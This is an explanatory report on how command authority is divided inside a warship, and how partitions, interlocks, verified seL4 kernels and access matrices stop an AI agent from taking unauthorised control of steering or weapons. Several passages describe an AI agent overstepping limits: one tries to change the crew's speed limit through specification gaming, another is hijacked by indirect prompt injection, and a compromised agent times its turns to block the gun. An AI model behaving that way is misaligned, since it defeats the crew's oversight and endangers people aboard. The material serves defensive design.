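# Unauthorised AI control of weapon and safety subsystems, and how command authority is divided inside a machine

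## What unauthorised control means inside a machine

A warship, aircraft or armoured vehicle is made up of subsystems, each with its own function, such as steering, propulsion or weapon release, and computers pass commands between them. Command authority is the right to make a subsystem act or to stop it from acting. Unauthorised control means doing either without that right. Saboteurs and network intruders could already do this before artificial intelligence, for example by moving a rudder. The problem now also involves AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and issue commands rather than only give advice, because builders are putting them aboard. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists a Chinese patrol ship and an American fleet of surface vessels among the military systems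 with documented uncrewed or AI-centred capabilities.

Control can fail in two ways. In an unauthorised action, a subsystem acts without a command from anyone with the right to give one, as when a gun fires or the engines stop. In a blocked command, a subsystem does not carry out an order from a person who has that right. Safety engineers already consider the two together. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards before they cause harm, the analyst asks of each command in a machine whether giving it could be dangerous and whether withholding it could be. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) also covers commands that come too early, too late or out of order, and commands that stop too soon.

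Each check added to stop a stray signal from firing a gun can also block a lawful order, so reducing one risk tends to increase the other. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs American autonomous weapons, openly accepts this trade-off. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and never engaging is ruled out as a way to reach the lowest possible risk. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) emphasises the risk of blocked commands, requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend.

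The memorandum is also relevant to whose commands count as rightful, because it defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". By this definition, an AI agent is not part of the chain, and any authority it has aboard a ship is delegated by a person.

### An example vessel

An invented patrol vessel with a crew and one gun can serve as an example. It is simpler than any real ship but has the relevant parts.

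| Part | What it does | What it may command |
|---|---|---|
| Crew console | Carries the helm, throttles, displays and firing control | Any subsystem, within the rights of the person logged in |
| AI mission agent | Plans the patrol and suggests contacts to inspect | Heading and speed, when the crew has handed these over |
| Camera and radar computer | Finds and tracks other vessels | Nothing; it supplies tracks |
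| Navigation computer | Holds charts and position | Rudder angle and engine power |
| Steering and engines | Move the ship | Nothing outside themselves |
| Weapon controller | Aims the gun | Gun movement, and a request to fire |
| Weapon interlock | Holds back firing until stated conditions are met | Release or refusal of a request |
| Event log | Records commands, decisions and sensor readings | Nothing |

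Suppose the officer of the watch wants to turn from due north to a heading of 040 degrees. She enters the heading at the console, which sends it to the navigation computer along with her identity and the current control mode. The navigation computer checks that she has steering authority in that mode and that the chart shows enough water on the new heading. It then calculates a rudder angle, say 10 degrees to starboard, and sends it to the steering gear, whose own controller confirms that the angle is within mechanical limits and moves the rudder. A sensor reports the angle the rudder reached, the compass shows the turn, and the event log records each step with its time. If the crew has handed the helm to the AI agent, the agent's headings go through the same steps and checks. Authority returns to the console when a person takes the helm.

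A firing command takes a longer route, deliberately interrupted by an interlock. The camera and radar computer supplies a track. The weapons officer selects it, and the weapon controller trains the gun. When she gives the order to fire, the console sends it to the weapon controller and the interlock on separate lines. The weapon controller turns the order into a firing request. The interlock checks that request against the officer's consent, which it received on its own line, and a short list of conditions, such as that the gun does not point across the ship's own deck and that nobody has set the maintenance lock. If every condition holds, the request reaches the gun. Firing therefore requires both the weapon controller, which can only request a shot, and the interlock, which can only permit one, and the AI agent has no channel to either.

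An agent at the helm can still affect the gun. The ship's heading determines whether the target lies across the deck, so an agent that holds the wrong heading will cause the interlock to block the gun from firing, even though every part of the firing path works as designed. STPA was developed for problems like this. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that the method assumes accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components, even when none of them has failed. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its legs deployed as planned during the descent. Sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration, within their specification, and sent a momentary signal to the computer, which shut down the descent engines as its own specification required. The lander fell and hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour.

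### Four causes of a refusal

Now let the weapons officer give the order to fire, and let nothing happen. There are four possible causes.

The refusal may be correct. Engineers call this inhibition, meaning that the interlock is working as intended and blocks the shot because a condition required by the rule has not been met. Similarly, the navigation computer might reject a heading that leads onto a shoal.

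A blocked shot may come from an operator or mode error. For example, the console may be in training mode, or the previous watch may not have signed off, so the system still applies the wrong officer's rights. The equipment is working here too, so this case is easy to confuse with a correct inhibition, but the officer is entitled to fire and could do so after changing a setting.

A malfunction means that something is broken, such as a severed cable, a software fault, or a sensor on the gun mount that reports the wrong angle. Thomas's list of reasons why a proper command goes unexecuted also includes less obvious ones, such as delayed feedback, conflicting commands from two controllers, and missing communication between them. All of these can occur on a vessel that both a helmsman and an AI agent can steer.

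The last possibility is compromise, meaning that someone or something without authority has caused the refusal, perhaps by altering the list of conditions or feeding the interlock a false gun angle.

All four look the same to the officer. The Department of Defense directive does not separate them much either. Its definition of "failure" includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, spoofing and enemy cyber-attacks, and it covers any "actual or perceived" loss of function, so even a correct inhibition might qualify if the crew took it for a fault. A broad definition is reasonable for an official who has to approve a weapon and wants to reduce everything on the list. A crew needs to tell the causes apart because the remedies conflict. Working around a dead sensor may be sensible, but working around a correct inhibition could put a shell through the ship's own wheelhouse. Restarting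 a computer may fix a malfunction, but it may also erase evidence of an intruder.

The directive requires an interface that gives operators "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A lamp marked NOT READY would arguably satisfy the wording on status, but the officer would still not know the cause. There is a separate field of research on how far software can find the cause by itself.

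### Three routes to compromise

The traditional threat is an outside attacker who gets into the ship's network through a radio link, a maintenance laptop or a tampered spare part, and sends commands that appear to come from the console. The AI agent need not be involved.

An attacker can also steer the agent without attacking the network. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses dangers that arise when an AI model's output controls other software. NIST names indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the model's training data. On the patrol vessel, the planted text might be in a port notice or a radio message. The agent then issues a harmful heading under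 its own valid credentials, so the navigation computer has no forged identity to detect.

Finally, an agent may exceed its permissions without any attacker being involved. NIST lists this too, saying that models may take harmful actions "even in the absence of adversarial inputs", for example through specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. An agent ordered to keep a contact in view might find that the crew's speed limit prevents this and try to change the limit. "Compromise" is a slightly awkward word for this, as nobody has broken in, but the effect on the ship is the same because a command takes effect that nobody with the right to give it has given.

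The three routes leave different evidence for an investigator. A forged console command may contradict what the crew remembers doing. A hijacked agent has hostile text somewhere in its inputs, which can be found only if the inputs were kept. An agent that overstepped unprompted leaves neither kind of evidence. The differences matter much less to the designer of the interlock, because a barrier that limits what the agent can reach works regardless of why the agent overstepped.

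### Autonomy is a separate question

Public debate about military AI is mostly about autonomous weapons, which are easily confused with unauthorised AI control. The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system selects targets itself, but a person can step in and end the engagement. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role rather than the technology's sophistication, and that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

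Whether a weapon acts autonomously does not determine whether a given shot was authorised. Suppose the patrol vessel's gun has a defensive mode in which it picks out and shoots down incoming missiles unaided. If the navy approved the mode and the captain switched it on, the gun is acting autonomously and with full authority. The directive exempts such a system from its special senior review if an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed platform against sudden or massed attack by engaging objects and not people. Most other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. If an intruder aims the gun by hand from a stolen laptop, the gun is not acting autonomously, but the intruder's control is unauthorised.

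The two questions overlap when a machine can do more than it is allowed to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, describes weapons that can operate fully autonomously but that forces field as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". One example is Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly complete a whole mission by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. The article attributes that restraint to both system design and operating procedure. The difference matters here because a compromised controller can skip the human decision if only a procedure protects it, while an interlock that waits for consent on its own line is harder to skip.

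Rights can also depend on a machine's operating mode. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it attacks, may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed operation as the mission changes. Whoever can change the mode can then change the rights, so the mode switch needs as much protection as the trigger. The directive's testing rules touch on this, since changes to how a weapon moves from one operating state to another may require a new operational test of the whole system.

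The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover an agent that took over the rudder of a survey ship. The White House memorandum, issued in June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days. The deadline passed in September, and by early October there was no news of a new version.

### The terms of separation

Engineers separate the parts of such a vessel using a few ideas, most of them decades old. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents to NIST's request that established security principles still apply to AI agents but need adapting.

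A partition is a compartment of a computer whose software can affect other compartments only through listed channels. The patrol vessel might run its AI agent and its navigation software in separate partitions on the same processor, connected by a single channel that carries heading and speed. An attacker who takes over the agent completely can send the navigation software only headings and speeds, which it can still reject. A small core program called the separation kernel keeps the partitions separate except for the listed channels.

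Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the rights its task needs, and it determines which channels exist. The agent plans patrols, so it gets channels for headings and speeds but none to the interlock, because patrolling doesn't require access to it. Designers can record these rights in an access matrix, a grid of who may do what to which object. People tend to follow the rule less strictly over time, because every new feature is a reason to open another channel and few people have a reason to close one.

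A partition limits who can send a command, while an interlock limits when a command can take effect, whoever sent it. The interlock's value depends on its independence from the weapon controller. If both get the gun angle from the same sensor, one false reading can defeat both, so the ship effectively has one safeguard even though the drawings show two. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event defeats several supposedly independent safeguards.

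The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security property to hold. "Trusted" here means that the ship depends on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust. For the property "the gun never fires without an officer's consent", the patrol vessel's base includes the interlock, the consent line, the part of the console that produces the consent, and the hardware beneath them. The AI agent and the camera computer are outside it. For the property "the gun fires at what the officer meant to hit", the base also includes the camera computer, because the officer relies on the track it displays to choose a target. For "a lawful order to fire always takes effect", the base includes nearly every part of the firing path, including the power supply. A designer can therefore keep the base small much more easily when guarding against unauthorised actions than when guarding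 against blocked commands.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof about a separation kernel covers every input the software could receive, which testing cannot do. It applies only to one version of the code, on hardware that behaves as the proof assumes, and it does not establish whether anyone listed the right channels. Formal models of authority can reveal that a set of rules would let a right pass to the wrong holder, but they do not show whether the installed software follows those rules.

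Weapon-safety rules record what authorities require, often after accidents, but they are not evidence that a particular weapon complies. If a red team of specialists hired to break in succeeds, that proves a way in exists, but a failure shows only that this team did not find one in the time it had. Flight tests add real sensors, delays and weather, but their results provide little evidence about conditions other than those flown.

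Tests and incidents involving AI agents can show that an agent is able to overstep its permissions and sometimes does, but counting them does not establish how often this would happen on a ship, where the tools and limits differ. Government auditors see real programmes from the inside, although their public reports usually omit the system's name and the details of the weakness. Research on detection mostly relies on faults that the researchers inserted themselves. Scores are exact because the right answer is known, but an attacker who studies the detector may evade it better than those faults did. Accident investigators reconstruct causes more fully than anyone else. However, they come in after a loss, so they seldom learn of refusals that a crew sorted out in half a minute.

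## Mathematical proofs that compartments hold

Partitions protect the patrol vessel only if the separation kernel that enforces them works. An intruder in the AI agent's partition who found a flaw in the kernel could ignore the list of channels and write anywhere, including to the weapon interlock. Researchers have proved mathematically, under stated assumptions, that the code of one kernel, seL4, keeps partitions apart.

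### The reference monitor and the separation kernel

In 1972 a US Air Force panel led by James Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a single mechanism that checks every request a program makes for a shared resource. *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues, 2008) lists the panel's three requirements: the mechanism must be tamper-proof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The patrol vessel's interlock is a reference monitor for the gun. It would stop being one if a maintenance laptop could rewrite its conditions, if a spare cable let the weapon controller bypass it, or if its program grew too long to check.

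Early designers built the reference monitor into the operating system and had it enforce one security policy for the whole computer. Routine jobs such as printing and backups did not fit the policy, so designers exempted the programs that did them, and each exempted program then had to be as trustworthy as the kernel. The standard policies also did not suit encryption devices, which must pass secret messages to a public network, but only through the component that encrypts them. The policies could not express this restriction.

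John Rushby, a co-author of the 2008 paper, proposed the separation kernel in 1981 as a solution. The kernel only enforces the partitions and their channels, and contains no rules about secrets or weapons. Small trusted programs in some of the partitions make the security decisions. Rushby held that programs sharing a computer should be as isolated as if each ran on its own computer, with wires only between the listed pairs.

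### Dividing memory and time

A separation kernel assigns each partition an area of memory. The processor's memory management unit checks each address a program uses against the area assigned to its partition. The kernel also makes the partitions take turns using the processor.

Aircraft builders use the same method in integrated modular avionics, where several functions share a computer instead of having one each. ARINC 653, the aviation standard for such systems, defines how applications interact with a partitioned operating system. The engineer who assembles the system fixes each partition's memory and a repeating schedule of processor time before flight.

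Suppose the patrol vessel used a cycle of 100 milliseconds, with 40 for the AI agent, 30 for navigation, 20 for the weapon controller and 10 for the interlock. If the agent's software gets stuck in a loop, its turn still ends after 40 milliseconds and navigation runs on time. However, a firing request that arrives just after the interlock's turn has ended waits 90 milliseconds, and navigation cannot use any time the agent leaves idle. The engineer could give the interlock several shorter turns, but this would require more switching.

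Avionics partitioning guards mainly against faults, while a separation kernel must also withstand malicious code in its partitions. Boettcher and colleagues therefore want a separation kernel to be much smaller than an avionics kernel. They put the separation kernel at a few thousand lines of code and the avionics kernel at ten thousand or more.

### Drawing the channels before building them

MILS, which originally stood for Multiple Independent Levels of Security, is a design method built on separation kernels. The designer first draws the system as boxes joined by one-way arrows, using as many as needed to keep each trusted box as simple as possible, and only then decides which boxes will share a processor. By 2008, according to Boettcher and colleagues, developers had proposed or begun MILS-like designs for the F-35 fighter and the Zumwalt-class destroyer.

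Formally, each box in the drawing is a state machine with its own region of memory, and no two regions overlap. An arrow from P to Q is a part of P's memory that Q may read. A box can read its own region and the arrows that point to it, but can write only to its own region.

The builder then has to justify the drawing and the machine separately. For the drawing, the builder must show that each trusted box does its job (for example, that the interlock refuses a request without consent) and that these jobs, combined with the absence of arrows between certain boxes, give the property the ship needs. For the machine, the builder must show that the kernel separates partitions and that its settings match the drawing. Even if the kernel works correctly, a mistake in the settings could open a channel that isn't in the drawing.

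### What researchers have proved about seL4

seL4 is an open-source microkernel, a kernel cut down to the few functions that need full control of the hardware. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts it at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, against tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. Heiser works at UNSW Sydney, home of the team that created seL4. He notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in commercial systems built on microkernels too, so small size alone is not enough.

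The central proof, finished in 2009, is of functional correctness. It connects the C code to an abstract specification, which describes what each kernel operation should do. For any starting state s and any sequence of events e:

behaviours of the code (s, e) ⊆ behaviours of the specification (s, e)

The proof shows that the code never does anything the specification does not allow. This rules out crashes, memory overflows and similar bugs in the verified code. A computer program checked every step of the proof. Heiser counts 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,500 lines of C, and 11 person-years, not counting work on the reusable tools. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, give around 25 person-years for the same proof.

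A kernel can correctly implement a specification that lets partitions interfere, so researchers also proved security properties of the specification. These properties compare the running machine with a policy P, which lists each arrow in the drawing as an entry of the form (holder, right, target). The kernel records each actual right as a capability, an unforgeable token that names one object and what its holder may do to it.

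**Authority confinement** means that nobody gains a right the policy does not list. Let R(s) be all the rights that the tokens confer in state s. For every later state s′:

if R(s) ⊆ P, then R(s′) ⊆ P

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves that a program cannot gradually collect rights until it holds one its designers never meant it to have, provided the policy meets certain conditions. For example, the running program must not have complete control over another component, and no component may hand tokens to another unless the policy already gives each complete control over the other. A maintenance program that can reconfigure the partitions would break these conditions, so its builders would have to verify its behaviour separately.

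**Integrity** limits what a component can change. Suppose component c runs and takes the machine from state s to state s′. For every memory location x:

if s′(x) ≠ s(x), then P allows c to change x

This rules out tampering with another partition's data, either directly or by causing the kernel to do it. The theorem holds whatever code runs inside c, even a copy of Linux that an attacker fully controls.

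**Intransitive noninterference** limits what a component can learn. "Intransitive" means that permission to send from A to B and from B to C does not imply permission to send from A to C directly, which is the "only through" that older policies could not express. For a partition v, let S(v) be v itself and every partition whose information may reach v through permitted arrows, given the order in which partitions run. In simplified form, for two starting states s and t and the same sequence of events:

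if s and t agree on everything in S(v), then v ends up the same in both runs

The property rules out leaks through the kernel's own records, which had undermined earlier designs. Murray and colleagues assume that all the software in the partitions is malicious and colluding, and that the attacker knows all the code and settings. To get the proof, they made the partitions run on a fixed schedule and banned the use of some kernel features across partition boundaries.

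### The patrol vessel as a graph

Suppose a builder replaces the vessel's separate computers with partitions on one processor running seL4. The builder also splits the crew console in two, because the program that displays the agent's suggestions should not also produce the officer's consent to fire. The policy then looks like this.

| Part | May write to |
|---|---|
| AI mission agent | Navigation (heading and speed); display (suggested contacts) |
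| Camera and radar | Agent, display and weapon controller (tracks) |
| Display and helm | Navigation (the crew's heading and speed); weapon controller (chosen track, order to fire) |
| Consent panel | Interlock (the officer's consent) |
| Navigation | Steering and engines (rudder angle, power); agent and display (position) |
| Weapon controller | Gun motors (aim); interlock (firing request) |
| Interlock | Gun (release); display (reason for a refusal) |

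Every program may also add entries to the event log, which writes to nothing.

Suppose an attacker takes over the agent's partition completely. The agent's row does not include the interlock, so integrity guarantees that the interlock's memory stays the same whenever the agent runs, whatever code the attacker puts in the partition. Authority confinement guarantees that the row never gets longer. The attacker therefore cannot change the interlock's conditions, send it a request or forge the officer's consent.

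These theorems cover what the agent can do by itself. The graph also has an indirect path from the agent through the display and the weapon controller to the interlock. If the display program has a flaw in how it reads suggestions, and the weapon controller has one in how it reads orders, an attacker could take over each in turn and send the interlock a firing request. The interlock would still block the request, because it has not received consent and no arrow in the table leads to the consent panel. For the property "the gun never fires without an officer's consent", sharing a processor therefore adds only the kernel to the trusted computing base.

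Noninterference also protects against a subtler attack, in which the agent detects the moment the officer gives consent and turns the ship just then to put the target behind the wheelhouse. The theorem rules out detecting consent through the kernel's records. The information could still reach the agent if the interlock, the display and the navigation software each passed it on, so the builder has to check what those programs send.

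One kind of seL4 message makes the sender wait until the receiver is ready. If the interlock reported its refusals this way, a compromised display could leave it waiting forever, and the next lawful order to fire would fail. Murray and colleagues exclude such messages between partitions because they also carry information from the receiver back to the sender. They use shared memory instead, with a signal that never makes the sender wait.

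### False data through a permitted channel

The agent may still send any heading and speed, including harmful ones. If headings are in whole degrees and speeds are in whole knots from 0 to 20, there are 360 × 21 = 7,560 possible messages. A tester could try all of them on the navigation software to see whether any makes it crash, which would be impossible if the agent could send free text or whole files. Testing sequences of messages is harder, because there are about 57 million possible pairs alone.

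None of this testing shows whether a heading is wise. The navigation software checks headings against the chart, but it cannot reject a safe course that takes the ship away from a smuggler or blocks the gun unless someone has written a rule for it. The agent can also send the display a false suggestion, which the officer may believe and act on at the consent panel. No theorem about the kernel covers this path through a person.

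*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the same limit on an autonomous helicopter that ran seL4. The camera software ran in its own partition, and the worst an attacker there could do was send incorrect data to the mission manager, the program that directs the flight. The mission manager checked the data before using it. A red team later attacked the helicopter in flight from inside the camera partition, and the partition contained the attack.

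According to the same article, architecture alone can enforce only properties that depend on which components can communicate with each other. This approach is less useful when a property depends on many or large trusted components. It suits "no shot without consent" well, but not "the agent steers sensibly", which depends on the whole agent.

### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs rely on a model of the hardware. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that the hardware is correct, has not been tampered with and is running within its operating conditions. It also lists about 340 lines of Arm assembly code that the proofs do not cover. Heiser adds that physical interference such as radiation or overclocking can make the processor misbehave, in which case "all bets are off". A ship's builder would therefore need separate evidence about heat, vibration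 and power.

Cameras, radars and network cards often write directly to memory for speed, bypassing the memory management unit. Murray and colleagues excluded such devices from their proof. Newer hardware can restrict them, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration covers this hardware, the kernel's start-up or its debugging interfaces.

The settings can also be wrong. A running system of this kind contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and tokens, too many to check by hand against a drawing. On the helicopter project, engineers described the drawing's boxes and arrows to a tool, which generated the settings and a proof that the rights between components matched the arrows. The researchers also proved that a precise model of the start-up program sets up those rights correctly, but they did not prove this for the program's code.

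Another gap affects anyone who wants to prove more, for example that the navigation software always handles the crew's orders correctly. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has yet fully proved that the kernel's specification matches what its English manual tells programmers to expect. The proofs are almost complete for a few cases, including a program that waits for a signal from another program.

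Timing is the best-known omission. Partitions on one processor share caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. One partition's activity changes what is in the cache and how fast the next partition runs, which can carry information that no arrow permits. Murray and colleagues left these timing channels out of their proof and argued that nobody can fully close them on modern commodity hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, notes that this gap affects only the confidentiality proof, not those of functional correctness and integrity. On the patrol vessel, a timing channel might leak an encryption key to the agent, but it would not let the agent write to the interlock.

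### The proofs in 2025 and 2026

Which proofs exist depends on the processor and the kernel version. In his March 2026 article, Heiser wrote that verification applied only to a single processor core and that work on several cores was in progress. He expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors (AArch64) by mid-2026. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced that Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification work, has since finished that proof.

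Proofs about time are less advanced than proofs about memory. seL4 has a variant for machines that mix critical and less critical tasks, which puts a strict limit on each task's processor time. Heiser's example is a network driver limited to 2 microseconds in every 10. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) reports that this variant now has a functional correctness proof on 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design, while the proof for 64-bit Arm continues. These limits matter because an agent that takes too much processor time can delay the crew's helm orders without writing to anything it shouldn't.

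The July release also fixed defects in code that the proofs had assumed to be correct. One defect, which affected some 32-bit Arm configurations that have proofs, could crash the whole system. The standard tools for building component systems do not give components the rights needed to trigger it. The theorems were still valid because they did not cover the faulty code, but a crash would have stopped both the navigation and the interlock. Work on new proofs had exposed a number of the problems fixed in that release.

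The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of the code that the proofs do not cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. Attackers will probably also look first at the unproved parts, so a builder who relies on seL4 needs a way to update the kernel on ships already at sea. That update channel becomes part of the trusted computing base.

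Time protection is a design for closing timing channels, but the proof that it works is unfinished. The kernel gives partitions separate areas of the larger caches. It clears the small caches at each switch, then waits until a fixed time to start the next partition, so that the time taken to clear them reveals nothing. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), presented at a seL4 conference in September 2026, reports that the Intel-type and Arm processors in earlier tests lacked some of the instructions this requires. A research processor based on RISC-V, developed with ETH Zürich, now has them. The presentation also described one-way channels designed to leak nothing backwards through timing, which have yet to be verified.

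### Separate computers instead

A builder could avoid most of these assumptions by giving each part its own computer. Two computers with no wire between them share no cache, kernel or schedule, so their separation needs no proof about software. Boettcher and colleagues include physical separation among their methods, but say it is seldom feasible for a complete design, though attractive for certain components.

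On the patrol vessel, for example, the seven programs and the event log would need eight computers, each with a casing, a power supply, cooling and spares. The table has twelve arrows from one program to another, and the log adds seven, so the builder would need nineteen one-way links where the shared processor needs none. The extra weight might be acceptable on a ship but would reduce a small aircraft's payload or range. If the builder saved cable by connecting all the computers to one network switch, the switch would become a shared part that could fail or carry forged messages. One-way links also need special hardware, because an ordinary cable carries traffic in both directions.

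A mixture makes more sense for this vessel. The interlock is small, rarely changes and has the worst consequences if it fails, so it justifies its own computer and a separate line to the consent panel. The AI agent also needs its own computer, because large AI models usually run on many cores or on graphics processors that write to memory directly, and the seL4 proofs cover neither arrangement. Navigation, the display and the weapon controller could share a processor under a verified kernel. The agent's computer would connect to that processor by a single link that accepts only headings, speeds and suggested contacts, and software on the shared processor would still have to check every one.

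## Formal models of who may command what

The seL4 proofs show that a kernel enforces a list of rights, but the designer still has to write the list, deciding, for example, whether the engineer may stop the gun or the AI agent may steer. Computer scientists have modelled such lists since about 1970, and the models show how a harmless-looking right can lead to a dangerous one.

### The access matrix

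Butler Lampson, an American computer scientist, developed the access matrix in papers from 1969 and 1971. It is a grid with a row for each subject (a person or program that makes requests), a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman formalised it in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). The state of a system is a triple (S, O, P), where S is the set of subjects, O is the set of objects and P[s, o] is the set of rights that subject s has over object o. The system allows s to use right r on o only if r is in P[s, o].

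A builder can store the matrix by column or by row. If it is stored by column, each subsystem keeps an access list of those who may command it. This makes it easy to see who can fire the gun, and to remove someone from the list. If it is stored by row, each holder carries a set of capabilities, the tokens that seL4 uses. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), call them tickets. Storing the matrix by row makes it easy to see what an attacker would gain by taking over the AI agent.

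Crews change every few hours, so a ship would attach rights to roles rather than names. The officer who signs on as helmsman gets the helmsman's rights and loses them when she signs off. The designer can also make some roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody acts as both captain and engineer in the same transaction.

### A matrix for the patrol vessel

"Control" of a subsystem covers several different powers. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, separate the powers to propose, authorise, approve, command, veto, change policy and execute, among others. Six powers are enough to describe the patrol vessel. Proposing an action has no effect until someone accepts the proposal. Approving an action gives a consent that it requires, and executing it means issuing the command that makes the subsystem act. Inhibiting holds a subsystem back, overriding sets an inhibition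 aside, and changing settings alters the limits or conditions themselves. The matrix below also includes reading, and adds to the earlier example a rule that the captain must approve the use of the gun.

| Holder | Steering | Engines | Sensors | Weapon controller | Interlock | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | Execute, inhibit, override | Execute, inhibit, override | Read | Inhibit | Approve firing; approve new settings; override jointly with weapons officer | Read |
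| Weapons officer | None | None | Read | Execute, inhibit | Approve firing; inhibit; override jointly with captain | Read |
| Helmsman | Execute, inhibit | Execute, inhibit | Read | None | None | Read |
| Engineer | Inhibit, change settings | Inhibit, change settings | Read, change settings | Change settings | Propose new settings | Read |
| AI agent | Propose; execute while it has the helm | Propose; execute while it has the helm | Read | None | None | None |

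Every subsystem adds entries to the log automatically, and nobody aboard can alter or delete them. The agent cannot read the log because the log records when an officer consents to fire.

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is best known for eight design principles, and most of them affect this table. Least privilege accounts for the cells marked "None". Under fail-safe defaults, a holder has only the rights the table lists, so the ship blocks any command whose entry the designer forgot. Complete mediation means the interlock checks every shot and never reuses an earlier answer. Economy of mechanism keeps the interlock's list of conditions short. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys instead of one. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* illustrate it with two parties who must agree before a missile launch.

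The remaining principles are easier to neglect. Least common mechanism discourages shared parts, so the captain's approval and the weapons officer's consent should not pass through the same program. Open design requires that the ship stay safe even if an enemy obtains the table. Psychological acceptability requires controls that are easy to use. If signing on takes two minutes, the crew will leave the captain's session open all day, and anyone at the console will have the permissions in the captain's row.

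The interlock's settings follow a related rule, separation of duty, which David Clark and David Wilson set out in 1987 for commercial records. In a company, one employee orders goods and another confirms that they arrived, so neither can single-handedly make the company pay for goods that never arrived. On the vessel, the engineer drafts a change to the interlock's conditions and the captain approves it.

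### Finding every group that could fire the gun

According to the table, only the weapons officer can order the gun to fire. Wu and colleagues give a method for finding every other group that could make it fire. A group X has execution authority over an action if it can cause the action without needing a decision from anyone outside X. The group is minimal if no smaller part of it could do the same. The analyst has to consider updates, overrides and recovery procedures as well as the normal route.

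The normal route gives the group {captain, weapons officer}. If the engineer could change the interlock's settings alone, {engineer} would also be a group, because the engineer could remove the need for consent and then reconfigure the weapon controller. Separation of duty enlarges that group to {captain, engineer}, which still leaves out the weapons officer. A designer who objects to this could make the interlock accept new settings only in harbour and with a third signature from ashore.

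Wu and colleagues applied the method to a protocol from Havenlon, the security company where they work. Normal operation required five independently controlled parties, but replacing a certificate opened a route that required only three. The team analysed the protocol's design without attacking a working system, and does not claim to have found every route.

### When no algorithm can find a leak

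Rights also change during a voyage, for example when the helmsman hands over to the agent. Harrison and colleagues model each such change as a command with a condition and a list of operations:

if *execute* is in P[helmsman, steering], then enter *execute* into P[agent, steering]

The operations can enter or delete a right, and create or destroy a subject or an object. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands from a given starting matrix could put a right where it does not belong. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every rights system.

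The proof uses a rights system to imitate a computer. The matrix cells serve as the computer's memory, the commands carry out its steps, and the last command leaks a right only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any program stops, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 is impossible. The imitation needs unlimited memory, which it gets by creating new subjects.

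A ship's designers can avoid the problem by fixing its subjects, objects and rights in advance. With 5 holders, 6 subsystems and 7 kinds of right, the matrix has 210 yes-or-no entries. There are 2²¹⁰ possible matrices, a finite number, so a search must eventually end. If rights depend only on the operating mode (one of four) and on whether the agent has the helm, there are 8 matrices to check, with 1,680 entries in total.

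Harrison and colleagues note that their result does not rule out answering the question for a particular system. They also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, which they admit are "not terribly realistic". In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected an error in a proof about this special case, but the general result still stands.

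*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) is a recent example of the finite approach. It models the rules for an AI agent that plans, calls tools and learns. A program checked all 273 reachable states of the model and confirmed five properties, including that the agent cannot call a tool without a capability. The program also flagged five deliberately broken models. The result applies only to the model, so the builder needs separate evidence that the installed software matches it.

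AI agents can bring the original difficulty back, because some create helper agents to do part of their work, which amounts to a command that creates a subject. If the patrol vessel's agent could create any number of helpers and pass rights between them, the finite check would no longer apply. The designer can cap the number of helpers or forbid them to hold rights of their own.

### The confused deputy

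Even a correct matrix may not stop an agent with few rights from using the rights of a program that has more. Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. In his example, a compiler, which is a program that translates code, had the right to write to a computer centre's billing file. A user without that right told the compiler to send its output there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

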